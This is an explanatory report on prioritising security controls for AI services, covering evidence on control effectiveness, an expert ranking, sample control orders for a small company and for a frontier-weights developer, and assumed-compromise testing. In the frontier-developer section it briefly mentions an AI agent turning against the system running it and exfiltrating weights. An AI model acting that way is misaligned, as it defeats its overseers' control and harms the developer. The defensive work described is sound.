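Companies also reported their own controls, and had a reason to answer favourably because insurers now require many of them. Marsh tested each control separately, although companies that have one tend to have others. This may be why fixing high-severity flaws quickly has a higher ratio than fixing the more serious critical ones. A company that can fix even the less urgent flaws within a week is probably well run in other ways.

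Company size can completely hide a control's benefit. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a code or a physical key, in addition to a password. Suppose MFA halves the risk of an incident at every company, from 8% to 4% at large companies and from 2% to 1% at small ones. Suppose also that there are 1,000 companies of each size, and that 80% of the large ones use MFA but only 20% of the small ones do. The 1,000 companies with MFA then have 34 incidents, and the 1,000 without it have 32. The ratio of incidents without MFA to incidents with it is 0.94, so MFA appears slightly harmful. Marsh's ratio for MFA on administrator accounts was 0.85, and a similar effect could explain it.

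The ranking also changed in Marsh's 2025 update, which put security software on each machine first, followed by monitoring, staff training and planning for incidents, according to Risk Academy's *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk*. Marsh found that companies that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, which means the other companies were only about 1.15 times as likely to have one. Well-run companies are presumably more likely to rehearse, which could explain some of the difference.

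*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 studies, including Marsh's, that linked controls to incidents at real organisations, so it is a better guide than any one ranking. Reducing the attack surface was consistently the most effective measure, followed by installing updates quickly. For example, the insurer Coalition found that companies running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

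MFA had the most puzzling results. A Microsoft study found that it cut the risk to individual accounts by 99%, but in Marsh's study even companies that used it widely had a ratio of only 1.44. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies apply it inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. The two studies also measure different things. MFA protects logins, but an intruder who exploits a flaw in a VPN may never need to log in.

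Most of the reviewed studies show correlations, and many relied on external scans. These can detect an open port but not whether a company separates its databases or filters outbound traffic, so the review contains almost no evidence about compartments. Both authors are affiliated with Coalition, which supplied some of the evidence. But commercial bias probably doesn't explain the result, because the measures that did best are mostly routine work that nobody can sell as a product.

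### An expert ranking for AI

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts what the AI security field should work on. They interviewed five people to draw up an initial list of 60 projects, then had 14 others add to it and score each project's importance at a workshop. Seven more estimated the effort. Cost-effectiveness was calculated as:

importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

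A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states ranked first for importance, followed by sharing information about threats, permission frameworks for AI agents, and confidential computing. The most cost-effective project was a public collection of security guidance, which scored low on importance but would be easy to create.

Only 4.2 points separate first place from fourth in the importance ranking. The researchers converted the experts' scores of 1 to 5 into values from −10 to 100, with a 4 worth 10 and a 5 worth 100. If one of the 14 experts had given the fourth-place project a 5 instead of a 4, its average would have risen by about 6.4 points, enough to put it first.

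The ranking is also for the whole field, so it means something different for a single company. Confidential computing has the lowest published cost-effectiveness score, 0.02, partly because many others are already working on it. Their work gives funders a reason to look elsewhere, but it makes the technology easier for a company to buy. Gekker and colleagues disclose that some of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits, and that several of the recommendations could expand its market. Independent reviewers checked the paper with this in mind.

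### Official guidance

Official guidance on AI mostly consists of lists. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and warns readers not to treat the actions under them as a checklist or a fixed sequence. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency, CISA and partner agencies in four other countries, is more practical. It covers the deployment environment, the AI system itself, and its operation and maintenance, but it doesn't rank the measures, so a company that can afford only a few has to choose for itself.

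RAND's five security levels give a rough order for adding controls, because each level adds protection against a more capable attacker. For updates, CISA's catalogue gives a starting point. Attackers exploit only about 5% of known vulnerabilities, according to a study that Woods and Seymour cite, so starting with the catalogue saves a lot of work. But a flaw enters the catalogue only after attackers have exploited it. Eclypsium (2026), which sells security for network devices, recommends treating the catalogue as a minimum and concentrating on internet-facing equipment.

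The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme is a short list of basic security measures that companies must adopt to win some public contracts. In one study, the measures at least partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137 vulnerabilities that affected four imaginary companies. Woods and Seymour expect the real figure to be much lower, because the study assumed prompt updates and chose vulnerabilities at random, whereas attackers choose the ones that work best.

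### A five-person company with an open-weight model

No study has tested the two sequences below. They are judgements based on the evidence above and the incidents described earlier. "Containment" means limiting what an intruder can do after getting in.

Suppose five people run a small version of the chat service on rented GPUs. Theft of the weights wouldn't harm them, because they use a model that anyone can download. They need to protect their customers' records, their credentials and their GPU bill.

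| Order | Control | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close everything to the internet except the gateway, and replace all default passwords and keys | Breadth |
| 2 | Require a physical key or passkey for every administrator's login, including those for code and cloud accounts | Depth |
| 3 | Install updates automatically after a day's delay, or immediately if attackers are already using the flaw | Breadth |
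| 4 | Give each component only the permissions it needs, and block outgoing connections by default | Containment |
| 5 | Keep backups under a separate account and practise restoring them | Containment |

Closing unused services comes first because it takes an afternoon, needs little upkeep and leaves less software to update. Nearly one in ten of the exposed LiteLLM gateways that Wiz tested still accepted the example key. Securing logins comes next because one stolen cloud password could undo every other control. Updates come third only because they take continuing effort.

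The company should avoid running its own VPN appliance if it can. With a hosted access service, the supplier would handle most of the updates. This adds a dependency, and third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, but five people are unlikely to maintain an appliance better than a specialist.

Backups help only if the company can restore them. Coalition (2026) reports that 86% of businesses refused to pay ransoms in 2025 and suggests that backups and response plans made this possible. In an earlier study that Woods and Seymour describe, having backups made no measurable difference to whether victims paid, but 65% of victims that could recover paid, compared with 84% of the rest.

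A second prompt filter, a monitoring product and confidential inference can wait. An alert for unusual cloud spending takes minutes to set up and could reveal stolen GPU time. If the service runs programs for its customers, the fourth control should come first, because strangers can influence what runs inside the service from the first day.

### A developer guarding frontier weights

A developer of one of the most capable models has a different problem, because it can't take back a stolen copy and its attackers may include governments. We assume that it already does everything the small company does and has a full-time security team.

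| Order | Control | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find every copy of the weights, delete those nobody needs, and remove unnecessary access to the rest | Breadth |
| 2 | Cap the combined outgoing data from every place that holds a copy | Containment |
| 3 | Require two people to approve access to the weights, new engine code and changes to the cap | Depth |
| 4 | Put training, serving and tools in separate compartments with separate administrators | Containment |
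| 5 | Run the engine in trusted execution environments, and release the weights key only to known machines | Depth |

The search for copies comes first because a cap can't protect a backup that nobody remembers. The cap comes second because it slows theft by several routes, including ones the developer hasn't found. It would also slow an AI agent that turned against the system running it, which is one of the threats Gekker and colleagues prioritise. Two-person approval comes third because it stops one dishonest person or stolen account from lifting the cap.

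Separate compartments take longer because researchers are used to moving freely between systems. Confidential inference comes last because it is hard to build and current hardware doesn't resist physical attacks. A developer that rents its GPU hosts might move confidential inference up to third, since it would otherwise have to trust every administrator at the cloud provider.

### Testing containment from the inside

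An ordinary penetration test starts outside the system, so if the testers fail to get in, the company learns nothing about its compartments. An assumed-compromise exercise skips the break-in by giving the testers control of one component, as if they had exploited a flaw in it.

The chat company could run one like this:

1. It chooses a starting point, such as the application server in one cell, and writes down what an intruder there should be able to reach.
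2. It creates fake customer accounts, puts a large dummy file beside the weights, and leaves a fake password in the server's settings that triggers an alarm when anyone uses it.
3. It gives the testers the ability to run commands on the server. A manager knows about the exercise, but the staff who handle alerts don't.
4. The testers try to reach the other components, the fake records and the dummy file, noting the time of every step.
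5. The company records when somebody notices, when that person works out which machine is affected, and when the testers lose access.

The written predictions make the result easy to judge. Suppose half the fake customers log in during the exercise. The testers should be able to get only those customers' records, because the database requires each customer's signed token. If they also get the records of a fake customer who never logged in, that boundary has failed, even if an alarm went off within minutes.

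The times matter most for the weights. Suppose the testers start on a GPU host, where they can already read the dummy file, and the company shuts them out after six hours. With a cap of 10 megabits per second, they could have copied 27 gigabytes, or less than 3% of a terabyte of weights. If they had first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, they could have copied about 11% of them. Without a cap, they might have taken everything before anyone noticed.

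One good result is weak evidence, because even if ten independent attempts to cross a boundary all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Ten attempts by the same team are not independent, so the company should vary the testers and the starting point, using an engineer's laptop one time and a harmless test package in the build system another. It should also repeat the exercise after major changes.

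A five-person company can do a smaller version in an afternoon. One person takes the application server's credentials and tries to reach everything else, while the others work normally. A discussion around a table takes even less effort and can show whether people know whom to call, but it can't reveal a firewall rule somebody forgot to remove.

At least one exercise should start from the company's own security tools. If testers with an administrator's login to the monitoring product can run commands on every host, that product is a second control plane, and the company should restrict access to it as strictly as to the first.
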